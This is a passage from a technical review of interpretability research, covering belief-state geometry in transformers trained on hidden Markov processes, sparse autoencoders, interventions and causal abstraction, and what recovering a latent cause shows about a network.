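Shai and colleagues trained a small transformer on a process called Mess3, which has three hidden states and three tokens. At each step, the state stays the same with probability 0.9 and otherwise moves to one of the other two. The resulting state emits its own token with probability 0.85 and each of the others with probability 0.075. The belief about the current state depends on the order of the tokens. If A belongs to the first state and B to the second, the belief is about (0.36, 0.59, 0.05) after "AB" and (0.59, 0.36, 0.05) after "BA".

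Three probabilities that add up to one define a point in a triangle, where each corner represents certainty about one state. Each of the three possible tokens maps the triangle onto a smaller one nearer to one corner. Sequences of two tokens give nine smaller triangles, sequences of three give twenty-seven, and so on. The beliefs that an ideal observer can reach therefore form a fractal.

The transformer had four layers and a 64-dimensional residual stream, the running activation at each token to which every layer adds its result. Shai and colleagues computed the correct belief for every possible input and used linear regression to predict it from the activations just before the output. They found a plane in the residual stream's space in which the activations reproduced the fractal in detail, with a mean squared error of about 0.0004.

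They checked that the regression had not created the pattern:

- The fractal appeared gradually during training, and the fit improved as the network's predictions did.
- A regression fitted to 20% of the inputs also worked on the remaining 80%.
- When they shuffled the beliefs among the inputs, the regression mapped every input close to the centre of the triangle.

The last check is the most informative because the shuffled beliefs had the same fractal shape. The regression cannot produce that shape from arbitrary activations.

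Mess3 cannot show that the network represents more than its next-token forecast, because the forecast determines the belief. The probability of A, for example, is 0.114 plus 0.659 times the current probability of the first state. A second process, Random-Random-XOR, emits two random bits, then a third that is 1 if exactly one of them was 1. An observer can reach 36 different beliefs about its five hidden states, but many of these beliefs give the same next-token forecast. Shai and colleagues compared the distances between pairs of beliefs with the distances between their representations in the network. The $R^2$, the share of variation in one set of distances that the other explains, was 0.95. It was only 0.31 when they used distances between next-token forecasts instead of distances between beliefs.

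Shai and colleagues got this result by running the regression on the activations of all layers together, because no single layer represented the beliefs well. They had expected the last layer to lose distinctions that do not affect the next token. But no operation in the network reads all the layers at one position at once, so the regression combined information that the network may never combine in this way. They also mention a transformer with hand-picked weights that solves the same task perfectly without representing the beliefs linearly, so good prediction does not require a linear representation.

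The 2024 experiments did not test whether the network used the plane. Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026) tested this on the same Mess3 network in *Pretty Linear Liars*. The beliefs could be read almost perfectly from the plane found by ordinary regression, but changing activations in that plane had virtually no effect on the output. A regression that penalized large weights, with the penalty chosen by intervention, found another plane, where changing activations shifted the predictions mostly as the belief update implies. The fractal was visibly distorted in this second plane.

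Some distortion is expected this close to the output because, as the previous section showed, the last activation determines the log-odds of the tokens linearly, but the beliefs in Mess3 are linear in the token probabilities. The log-odds of A against C are 1.92 when the first state is certain and 0 when the second is certain. Halfway between these two beliefs, a linear relation would give 0.96, but the correct value is 1.36. The directions that control the output therefore cannot contain an exact copy of the triangle.

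### Different hidden causes, the same sequences

In the Zero-One-Random process, every third token is chosen at random when it is emitted. Another model makes this random choice one step earlier. After emitting its 1, it moves with equal probability to a state that always emits 0 or a state that always emits 1. This model has four hidden states and produces exactly the same sequences as the original. After "01", the next token is already determined in the four-state model but not in the original, yet it is impossible to tell from any amount of text which model is right.

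A successful regression could not reveal it either. We turn the three-state belief into the four-state belief by splitting the probability of $S_R$ equally between the two new states. This operation is linear, so a linear map from activations to one belief gives a linear map to the other. After "01", the four-state belief is (0, 0, 1/2, 1/2) even if the coin has already landed on 1, because the network has a probability for each outcome but no variable for the outcome itself.

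Shai and colleagues point out that infinitely many HMMs can generate any given process, and they expect networks to represent beliefs over the states of a minimal model. But some processes can't be generated by any HMM with finitely many states. Riechers, Elliott and Shai trained networks on two such processes in *Neural networks leverage nominally quantum and post-quantum representations* (2025).

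One is the Bloch Walk, whose four tokens could be the results of repeated measurements on a single qubit, the basic unit of quantum memory. The other, the Moon process, cannot come from any finite quantum system either. We can describe both simply by keeping the update formula above and allowing negative entries in $\eta$ and $T^{(x)}$. The vector $\eta$ still gives the probability of every possible future, but its entries are no longer the probabilities of hidden states. In a minimal model, two texts have the same vector exactly when they give every future the same probability.

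Riechers and colleagues found these vectors by linear regression in transformers and recurrent networks. The angles between the recovered vectors matched those in the theory with an $R^2$ of at least 0.99. A classical model that predicts from only the last three tokens gave a poorer fit, with an $R^2$ between 0.42 and 0.56 for the Bloch Walk and 0.36 for the Moon process. Networks with random weights also gave a poor fit, so the pattern came from training.

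The classical model used for comparison is weak because it retains only three tokens and so represents many different texts identically. A classical model with more states could approximate the true vectors more closely. Still, a low-dimensional vector fits best among the candidates tested, and the networks' only information about how the data arose was the tokens.

These networks' activations are ordinary numbers, and nothing quantum happens inside them. A conventional computer can also generate the Bloch Walk to high precision by applying the update formula, so the same sequences could come from a qubit in a laboratory or from a short program. A network trained on them would receive the same data in either case, so we cannot determine from its activations which source produced the data.

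The sequences do determine their own probability distribution. In *Identifiability and minimality bounds of quantum and post-quantum models*, Riechers and Elliott (2025) show how to convert any two models, classical or quantum, to a canonical form, which makes it possible to check whether they generate the same process. The vectors of a minimal model are unique up to a linear transformation, so they are identifiable in a sense that the hidden states are not. This does not guarantee that a network represents them.

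### How attention constrains the update

The update formula processes tokens one after another, but a transformer processes the tokens of a text in parallel. At each position, an attention head adds up contributions from earlier tokens, with weights that cannot be negative. A multilayer perceptron (MLP) then transforms the result at each position separately.

Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, examined how a transformer with a single layer handles this on variants of Mess3. After attention but before the MLP, they found a fractal that differed from the fractal of correct beliefs. It closely matched what an observer would get by treating each token as separate evidence and adding up the corrections:

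$$P(S_d) + \sum_{s=1}^{d} \big[ P(S_d \mid z_s) - P(S_d) \big].$$

Here $S_d$ is the hidden state at the current position $d$, and $z_s$ is the token at position $s$. Older tokens matter less because the state may have changed since.

In a variant where the state persists with probability 0.7 and emits its own token with probability 0.6, one A raises the probability of its state from 0.33 to 0.60, a correction of 0.27. The correction is multiplied by 0.55 for each step further back the A occurred. Adding the corrections to 0.33 gives 0.75 after two As, close to the correct belief of 0.73. After ten As the sum is 0.92, but the correct belief is only 0.82. The sum is too high because it gives each A the full effect it would have on its own, while the correct update accounts for the evidence from earlier As.

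In the trained network, the attention weights fell with distance at close to the predicted rate and hardly depended on which tokens were present. The MLP then transformed the intermediate fractal into nearly the correct one. Piotrowski and colleagues also predicted when one attention head would not be enough. If the state usually changes at every step, a token A one step back is evidence against the state associated with A, while an A two steps back is evidence for it. A single head cannot alternate between adding and subtracting, and networks with one head performed worse on such data. In networks with two heads, one contributed the positive terms and the other the negative ones.

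These predictions concern how the network computes, so their success is better evidence about its mechanism than a readable fractal alone. It also shows that a network can compute a posterior using intermediate quantities that are not posteriors. The predictions matched closely only when the probability of a state emitting its own token was between about 0.2 and 0.6, but the original Mess3 experiment used 0.85.

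### Several causes at once

A text depends on many hidden causes, and the number of their possible combinations grows exponentially with the number of causes. In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) trained transformers on data generated by five processes, where a belief about the hidden state of each process varies in two dimensions. Every token encoded the outputs of all five, but nothing in the data marked the division into five processes. A single belief over all combinations of hidden states would vary in 242 dimensions, while five separate beliefs need only ten in total. After training, 11 dimensions accounted for 95% of the variance in the activations, and the beliefs about different processes lay in nearly perpendicular subspaces. Larger networks, with room for all 242 dimensions, gave similar results.

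Keeping a separate belief about each cause loses no information if the causes are independent given the tokens. To break this condition, the experimenters replaced some tokens with random ones. A genuine token is informative about all five processes and a random token about none, so the processes are no longer independent for an observer who cannot tell which tokens are random. The networks still used about ten dimensions at first, even though this made their predictions worse. When the noise was strong, they later used more dimensions, but with 20% random tokens they stayed close to separate beliefs throughout training. A trained network may therefore hold a simplified posterior that ignores some dependencies between causes.

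### Evidence from language models

The processes above have at most a few hundred tokens and known hidden states. Jerpelea (2026), in *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, brought the method closer to ordinary language. A language model wrote 400,000 short documents while the experimenter pushed its activations along one of eight SAE directions. The hidden state was the current direction, which stayed the same with probability 0.95 at each token and otherwise moved to a neighbour on a ring. A new 110-million-parameter transformer then learned from the text alone.

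A linear map from its activations explained 49% of the variance in the correct beliefs and identified the true state 57.7% of the time, compared with 12.5% for guessing and 76.2% for an ideal observer who had access to the first model. But much of this success required no knowledge of the ring. A control model, trained on text in which the state jumped to any of the other seven, reached 41% of the variance and 52% accuracy on the same documents. Before the first change of state in each document, when knowing the ring could not help, the two models were indistinguishable. The difference of eight percentage points in variance explained is the best evidence that the main model had learned how the hidden state moves.

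Language models can also infer a hidden process from a prompt, without further training. Dai, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs*, gave sequences from HMMs to 12 models with up to 8 billion parameters. The models' forecasts usually approached the best possible ones as the sequences grew longer. In Qwen-3-1.7B, linear regression recovered the beliefs and a noisy version of the fractal from the activations. But when Dai and colleagues replaced parts of the activations, predictions from a short window of recent tokens had the strongest effect across their settings. They conclude that the models approximate the ideal update instead of carrying it out step by step. The activations may then contain a good estimate of the full belief because recent tokens usually determine most of it.

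Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Beliefs*, studied a continuous hidden cause. They gave Llama-3.2-1B a long list of random numbers from a normal distribution, and after about 100 numbers its forecasts matched the distribution's mean and spread. As the mean varied, the activations moved along a curved path. Moving the activations halfway along a straight line between those for means of 300 and 700 shifted the forecast to about 500 but made it much too wide. Moving them along the curved path instead largely preserved the spread. A single direction would therefore describe this variable poorly.

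When the mean of the numbers suddenly changed from 300 to 700, the model's forecast moved quickly but stayed too wide for about 300 tokens. Sarfati and colleagues plausibly interpret the width as uncertainty about the new situation, but the model could also have inferred a wide bell curve. The next-number forecast does not distinguish these explanations, just as the next-token forecast did not distinguish "10" from "01".

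### Searching without the right answer

In all the experiments with known HMMs, the researchers computed the correct beliefs first and then looked for them in the network. A regression onto one model's beliefs will not reveal that the network uses a different set of variables. For ordinary text, nobody can supply the correct beliefs. Shai and colleagues expect a full belief state for natural language to have more dimensions than the residual stream, so a network would have to compress it in some unknown way.

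*Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (Levinson, 2026) searched Gemma-2-9B without choosing a hidden cause in advance. The method groups SAE directions and looks for groups whose combined activations fill a triangle or its higher-dimensional counterpart. In a small network with five known hidden processes, the method recovered all five, explaining 61% of the variance on average. In Gemma, it found 13 promising groups.

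A triangle alone is weak evidence, because several unrelated features can cover different parts of it without representing a mixture of possibilities. Levinson therefore tested whether position in the triangle predicted next-token probabilities better than the best single feature in the group. Five of the 13 groups passed, either near the corners or in the interior, and none of three randomly assembled groups did. Only one of the five also scored well when Levinson steered the model towards different corners, with 0.42 against 0.36 for the best random group. Its corners seemed to correspond to first, second and third person. This group had passed the first test only near the corners, not in the interior, where the possibilities are most mixed and a belief should differ most from any single feature.

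## What recovering a latent cause shows about a network

The most promising group that Levinson found in Gemma seemed to track whether a text is in the first, second or third person. Writers usually settle on a grammatical person before they write, so it is a latent cause of the text. If an analyst can read it off the activations reliably, it is tempting to reason as follows:

1. The analyst can recover grammatical person from the activations.
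2. So the network represents grammatical person.
3. So the network uses it to predict the next word.
4. So grammatical person is one of the units in which the network computes.

Each claim is stronger than the one before it and needs evidence of its own.

### How much work the decoder does

A language model's activations almost always determine its prompt, so any function of the prompt is recoverable in principle, including its grammatical person and whether its number of letters is a multiple of seven. A flexible enough decoder could recover the latter from any layer by reconstructing the prompt, counting the letters and dividing by seven. Because the decoder would be doing this computation, its success would not be evidence that the model does it too.

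For this reason, many researchers allow only simple decoders, usually linear ones, but nobody has settled how simple a decoder must be. Some have proposed measuring how much a decoder could memorise, and others reporting its accuracy together with its complexity. Many then hoped that interventions would make the question unnecessary, because an edit that predictably changes the output seems to show how the network itself encodes something.

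*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) shows that interventions have the same problem. The paper studies causal abstraction, a way of testing whether a network carries out a proposed algorithm. The analyst chooses a variable in the algorithm and looks for the part of the activations that corresponds to it. An interchange intervention then replaces that part with the value it has for a different input. If the network carries out the algorithm, the output should change as the algorithm implies.

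One of their test cases uses sentences like "Juana and Kristi found a mango. Kristi gave it to", which should continue with "Juana". The proposed algorithm has a single inner variable, which records whether the giver is the first or second person named. Here the giver is the second. If an intervention changes the variable to "first", the output should change to "Kristi".

The variable may be spread over many coordinates, so the analyst applies an invertible function, called an alignment map, to the activations, swaps one part of the result, and applies the inverse. Sutter and colleagues prove that if this map can be any invertible function, every algorithm for a task passes the test on every network that performs the task. They assume that the possible inputs are countable (as texts are), that the activations at every layer determine the input, and that some activation at every layer leads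 to each possible output. They also assume that the network has room for the algorithm's variables in the right order.

Such a map can work like a lookup table. One part of its result holds the variable, and the other holds a code for the whole sentence. When the analyst changes the variable to "first" for the sentence about the mango, no real sentence produces the resulting combination, so the map can send it back to any activation that makes the network output "Kristi". This can work even if the network never computed which of the two people was the giver.

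Sutter and colleagues also trained such maps on Pythia, a family of open language models in several sizes. With flexible maps, the algorithm got a perfect score on untrained models of every size tested, from 31 million to 410 million parameters. These results are even more worrying than the theorem, which does not cover untrained models because they cannot perform the task. With linear maps, the algorithm approached a perfect score in the largest model only late in training, roughly tracking the model's own performance. This seems to favour linear maps, but Sutter and colleagues say they cannot formally justify that intuition.

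Testing on new cases helps. The flexible maps failed, as a lookup table would, when the test sentences used names that had not appeared in training. New sentences with familiar names had not exposed this problem. The theorem guarantees only that a suitable map exists. On a small network that compared vectors, even flexible maps scored around 50% for one of the proposed algorithms, probably because the maps were still too limited.

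Philosophers faced a similar problem before neural networks were common. If any mapping from physical states to computational states is allowed, far too many physical systems count as running a given program. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) connects these "triviality arguments" to interpretability and warns that lax rules for mappings can admit too many claims about representation. It recommends studying the question through generalisation and prediction. Another option is to restrict the mappings in advance. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) allows only linear maps that never lengthen a vector, which rules out decoders that amplify a weak signal.

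### What an untrained network contains

Even a linear decoder can recover causes from an untrained network. For example, ICA can recover the two voices from a layer with random weights, since a random square matrix is almost always invertible.

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, looked for the same effect in language models. They trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on several randomised versions of each. One version replaced every weight with random noise of the same mean and variance as the trained weights. Another did the same but kept the trained embeddings, the vectors that represent each token at the input and output. A third used the model's own weights from before training. As a control, they kept the trained weights but gave every occurrence of a token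 a new random input vector, so the model could not tell one word from another.

To score the SAEs, they sampled 100 directions from each. A larger language model described each direction based on examples of text that activated it, then used the description to judge whether highlighted tokens in other examples activated the direction. They also used entropy to measure how widely each direction's activity was spread over different tokens. A direction that responds only to the token "file" has an entropy of zero, while one that responds equally to eight tokens has three bits.

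| Version of the model | Score for descriptions | Token entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Trained | High | Rises in later layers |
| Randomised weights | Similar in large models, lower in small ones | Mostly low, with no similar rise |
| Trained weights, random input vectors | Near chance | High in every layer |

Most directions in the randomised models responded to one token or a few. Such directions are the easiest to describe, which probably explains the high scores. The trained models' later layers had directions that responded across many tokens, as one would expect of more abstract features. The average score did not reflect this difference.

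One reply is that the SAEs on random networks were right. A direction for "file" tracks a real property of the text, and random weights do not destroy this information. Heap and colleagues make the argument precise for a single layer. If an input is a sparse sum of directions, $x = Dz$, then multiplying it by any matrix $W$ gives $Wx = (WD)z$. This changes the dictionary but not the coefficients $z$. Similarly, Zhong and Andreas (2024) recount in *Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers* an early finding that linear combinations of features from an untrained one-layer network did about as well on some vision tasks as fully trained networks.

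Random networks may also create some of the structure themselves. When Heap and colleagues passed dense random noise through an untrained two-layer network, an SAE could describe the outputs almost as sparsely as when the inputs were sparse. They leave open which effect matters more in language models.

The reply defends the SAEs but weakens the inference from recovery to representation. If "represents" means only that a simple decoder can find the information, untrained networks represent a great deal. To claim that training built the representation, an analyst has to show that an untrained network lacks it, which is often possible. Heap and colleagues cite earlier work on board games in which SAEs recovered much more meaningful structure from trained networks than from random ones. They suggest that, unlike a rare word, a concept such as a knight fork, where a knight attacks two pieces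 at once, may not appear as a sparse pattern in the raw data.

A related check randomises the SAE instead of the network. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) fixed either the encoder or the dictionary at random values, or let the dictionary move only slightly from a random start. On activations from real language models, these restricted SAEs scored about as well as fully trained ones, with 0.87 against 0.90 for descriptions and 0.73 against 0.72 for targeted edits to the model's knowledge. The SAE with a movable dictionary could still learn a good deal, because each direction could turn by up to 37 degrees, enough for one that started perpendicular to a meaningful direction to reach a cosine of 0.6 with it. Still, the results show that good scores on these tests leave the dictionary quite uncertain.

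### Using a cause and using a direction

To find out whether a network uses a cause, an analyst has to change something and watch the output. Menon, Shrivastava and colleagues (2024) did this in *Analyzing (In)Abilities of SAEs via Formal Languages*, using data from a process they had written themselves and so knew exactly. They trained small two-layer transformers on strings from three artificial grammars, then trained SAEs on the first layer's output.

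One grammar produces arithmetic in which operators come before the expressions they act on. An operator acts on one, two or three expressions, and a digit is a complete expression. To write a valid string, the model has to keep track of how many expressions are still missing. At the start, one is missing. An operator that acts on two expressions raises the number to two. If the next symbol is an operator that acts on three, the number rises to four, and a digit then lowers it to three. The string is complete when the number reaches zero.

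The SAE found a direction that was active exactly when one expression was missing. Menon and colleagues held this direction at zero, its largest value and the negative of that value while the model completed unfinished strings. If the model had relied on the direction, it should have stopped too early or too late. In all the examples they give, the model added exactly the right number of expressions, even when eight were missing. Directions for adjectives and other parts of speech gave a similar result in a simple grammar of English. Holding the adjective direction at different values had essentially no visible effect on which parts of speech the model wrote or on whether its sentences were grammatical.

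The model must use the count in some form, since more than 99% of the strings it generates are valid, but it does not depend on this direction. The second layer might read the count from other directions or recompute it from earlier tokens. The inference from representation to use therefore conflates using a latent cause with using the direction from which an analyst recovered it, and a network can do the first without the second.

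Menon and colleagues responded by adding a term to the SAE's training objective that rewards directions with causal effects. In early tests on the same grammars, the SAE often learned directions that were interpretable and had causal effects.

An edit that does change the output can also be misleading. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and colleagues, 2024) describes edits that work by activating a pathway the network does not normally use. For example, suppose an activation has two coordinates. The first is 1 for first-person text and −1 for third-person text, but no later layer reads it. The second is 0 for all real text, but a later layer would respond if it changed. Another route carries the information that determines the output, and it contributes 1 or −1. The output is this contribution plus twice the second coordinate.

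An analyst now edits the activation of a third-person text, (−1, 0), along the diagonal direction (1, 1) until its component in that direction matches that of a first-person text. The activation becomes (0, 1), and the output changes from −1 to −1 + 2 = 1, the output for first-person text. The edit appears completely successful even though neither coordinate affects the output on real text.

Makelov and colleagues found such cases in GPT-style tasks, one with names like those in the mango example and another with recall of facts, and they argue that the problem should be common. They do not conclude that researchers should give up on editing subspaces. In the task with names, earlier work had traced the circuit by hand, and an edit where that work located the feature was a genuine success. The extra evidence about the pathway distinguished this success from the problem cases.

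### Changing one concept at a time

If tense and sentiment are separate units of a network's computation, we should be able to change one without changing the other. Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *From Isolation to Entanglement*, tested this with sentences from a grammar that labels each sentence for voice, tense, sentiment and subject area. They trained several kinds of SAE on the activations of Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B and matched each concept to the direction that correlated with it most strongly.

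The concepts looked well separated when judged by correlations. Most directions predicted only one concept, but each concept was spread over several directions, and a classifier generally needed about ten directions to reach its best accuracy. Mueller and colleagues therefore expected that changing a direction would sometimes fail to change the concept it predicted but would rarely change other concepts.

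They set each matched direction to five times its largest normal value and used classifiers on the last layer to measure how the log-odds of every concept changed. Selectivity is the size of the intended effect divided by the total size of the side effects on other concepts. Independence is the effect of a concept's own direction on that concept, divided by the total effect that other concepts' directions have on it. The table gives averages for SAEs trained on data in which the concepts were only weakly correlated:

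| Type of SAE | Pythia: selectivity | Pythia: independence | Gemma: selectivity | Gemma: independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.29 | 0.32 | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| TopK | 0.84 | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.43 |
| Sparse shift | 0.29 | 0.42 | 0.37 | 0.50 |

A selectivity of 0.29 means that the side effects total more than three times the intended effect. That total covers every value of the other three concepts, so the intended effect may still be larger than any single side effect. Some concepts also had much higher selectivity than the average. Still, nothing in the correlations had suggested side effects this large.

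When Mueller and colleagues changed two directions at once, the result was almost exactly the sum of the two separate effects, with an $R^2$ of at least 0.98, so the side effects did not come from interference between directions. For example, suppose one direction raises the log-odds of past tense by 2 and of positive sentiment by 1, and another raises the log-odds of positive sentiment by 3. Using both raises the log-odds of positive sentiment by 4, but the first direction still changes two concepts.

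Five times the normal maximum is a large change, and smaller edits might have had cleaner effects. The matched direction may also have been the wrong one to edit, since the directions that best detect a concept in the input don't necessarily control it in the output. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence against treating a well-correlated direction as a unit than against treating the concept as one. The composites in the colour and shape example could also be recovered even though they were not units.

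### More than one set of units

Even clean control would not make a set of units unique. In an example from Geiger and colleagues, a circuit takes four bits, checks whether the first two are equal and whether the last two are equal, and outputs 1 if the two answers agree. We can describe it with one variable for each comparison, or with the first comparison and the output, where the output depends directly on all four bits. Each pair of variables determines the other, since the second comparison is true exactly when the first comparison and the output agree.

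The two descriptions differ about what it means to change the first comparison alone. In the first description, it means holding the second comparison fixed, which changes the output, while in the second it means holding the final answer fixed, which leaves the output the same. Each prediction is correct for its own intervention. An analyst must specify which interventions count as basic before saying which variables are the units.

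Once an analyst has assigned each concept to its own block of coordinates, some changes to the coordinates are harmless. Zaghw, Brendel and Reizinger (2026) prove in *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* that one can remix the coordinates within a block in any invertible way, and reorder coordinates while keeping track of which block each belongs to, without changing what any intervention on whole blocks means. Every other invertible change alters the meaning of some intervention for at least one possible set of concepts. The individual coordinates inside a block therefore have no fixed meaning, and only the whole block can be interpreted.

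This is encouraging for concepts spread over ten SAE directions, since an analyst could treat the ten as a group. However, the theorem assumes that someone has already found the right blocks and matched them to concepts. Zaghw and colleagues tested the idea on small autoencoders whose design matched the process that generated the data. They transferred edits from one autoencoder to four others with little error, after excluding six more that did not reconstruct the data well enough.

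### Matching claims to evidence

Joshi and colleagues argue that much of the confusion comes from drawing strong conclusions from the wrong kind of evidence. They use a classification by the computer scientist Judea Pearl, which separates observations, interventions and counterfactuals (claims about what would have happened in a particular case). Their running example is a chatbot's refusal to answer harmful requests:

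| Evidence | What it supports | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Observational: activations predict whether the model will refuse | Refusal is decodable at this layer | Whether the model computes refusal there |
| Interventional: replacing the activations changes how often the model refuses | The edit affects refusal under the conditions tested | Whether this is the only mechanism, and whether the edit works against new attacks |
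| Counterfactual: for one harmful request that the model answered, a particular edit would have made it refuse | The edit would have worked in that case | Whether it works for other requests |

Joshi and colleagues applied this scheme to 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers. Roughly half of the claims could be read as stronger than the method supported. Much of the ambiguity came from words such as "encodes", which some readers take to describe a correlation and others a mechanism. The researchers attribute this to unsettled terminology and do not suggest that the findings are unreliable.

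They also describe counterfactual claims as largely unverifiable without controlled supervision, which seems too pessimistic for a deterministic network. In medicine, nobody can give the same patient both the drug and the placebo under identical conditions. But an analyst can run a deterministic network on the same prompt with and without an edit, and nothing else will differ. A counterfactual about a particular edit is therefore easy to check. It is harder to check a counterfactual about a concept, such as what the model would have done if it had classed the request as harmful, because the analyst has to know which edit changes that concept and leaves the others alone. Mueller and colleagues' results show how difficult that is.

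Joshi and colleagues also argue that identifiability depends on the interactions available. Two iron filings, one magnetised, look and weigh the same, and only a magnet reveals the difference. Similarly, an analyst with a fixed collection of activations can distinguish fewer hypotheses than one who can also write new prompts and edit the network. Even with full access, some hypotheses remain indistinguishable, as the two divisions of the identity matrix showed.

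Joshi and colleagues discuss a more pragmatic proposal from 2025, in which Nanda and colleagues advise researchers to choose practical test tasks connected to an ultimate goal and to judge methods by their results on those tasks. On this view, a direction that reliably prevents harmful answers is valuable even if ten other directions would do the same, and even if none of them is a unit of the network's computation. Suppressing nudity in generated images, as described earlier, is a success of this kind.

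Joshi and colleagues reply that success on a test task tells us about other situations only if the test rules out explanations that would pass it but fail elsewhere. They point to classifiers built on SAE directions that worked on the original data and failed when the data changed. This is a fair warning about extrapolation, but it does not show that a direction must be unique to be useful. Their own list of what different tasks require supports the pragmatists. Classifying texts into two groups requires knowing the representation only up to an invertible linear map and a shift. Steering a concept may require only the block that contains it. Only editing individual pieces of knowledge requires each coordinate separately. A safety team could therefore use a direction without establishing that it is unique, as long as the team keeps testing it on the kinds of input that matter.

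### From computed features to causes in the world

An analyst can also reason in the opposite direction, from a quantity that a network computes and uses to a matching cause in the world. This would be valuable in science, where a network that predicts well might have detected something that people have missed. Joshi and colleagues cite evidence that chess grandmasters improved after learning concepts extracted from a network. Those concepts only had to be useful, though, and a scientist who wants to know what causes a disease needs concepts that also match real causes.

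The inference fails when the input does not determine the cause, because a network can then compute at most a probability distribution over the cause's possible values, and it may not compute even that. For example, the threshold network in the lamp example computes neither the lamp's strength nor a probability for it.

The inference also fails when causes vary together. If every cow in a set of photographs stands on grass and every camel stands on sand, a classifier can separate them perfectly by measuring how green the picture is. An analyst who finds that this feature responds to every cow and that the output depends on it may well label it "cow". Exposing the mistake would take a photograph from outside the set, such as one of a cow on a beach. Mueller and colleagues note that, in theory, even a few exceptions in the data can be enough to separate two such concepts. Correlations in the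 analyst's own data can cause the same problem. In Mueller and colleagues' experiments, classifiers trained to detect subject area and sentiment began to get worse once the correlation between the two exceeded about 0.5.

Some computed features exist only because of how the network works. The ten neurons that approximate $x^2$ are all necessary for the computation, but nothing in the world corresponds to any one of them. For this reason, Zaghw and colleagues use separate symbols for the factors that generated the data and the concepts an analyst abstracts from the network, and do not assume the two coincide. In their simulation, each block of the learned representation contained one factor of interest and one nuisance factor, so even a perfectly recovered block did not isolate a single cause.

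The count of missing expressions is a more favourable case, because a quantity useful for prediction is also part of the process that produced the data. A grammar can generate a string by starting with one placeholder and filling in placeholders from left to right, and the number of placeholders left is the number the model has to track. Menon and colleagues could confirm this match because they had written the grammar. Someone who had only the strings could not rule out a different process with the same output.

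Analysts often start from SAE directions without knowing whether the network computes them, which weakens the conclusion further. Korznikov and colleagues tested how well SAEs recover known directions, using artificial activations built from 3,200 directions in 100 dimensions, with about twenty active at a time. When all the directions were equally common, one type of SAE explained about 67% of the variance, but only three of the true directions had a close match in its dictionary. Another type recovered 99.9% of the true directions. When some directions were much rarer than others, as in real data, that type recovered 43% and three other types recovered between 7% and 9%, and the recovered directions were almost all among the most frequent. A dictionary can therefore contain many directions that match nothing in the process behind the data, and can miss most of the rare causes.

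The best way to test the reverse inference is to change the scene outside the network. A photographer can dim the lamp while leaving the surface alone, then restore the lamp and paint the surface darker. A feature that tracked the lamp would change only in the first case, but the threshold network's brightness feature changes in both.
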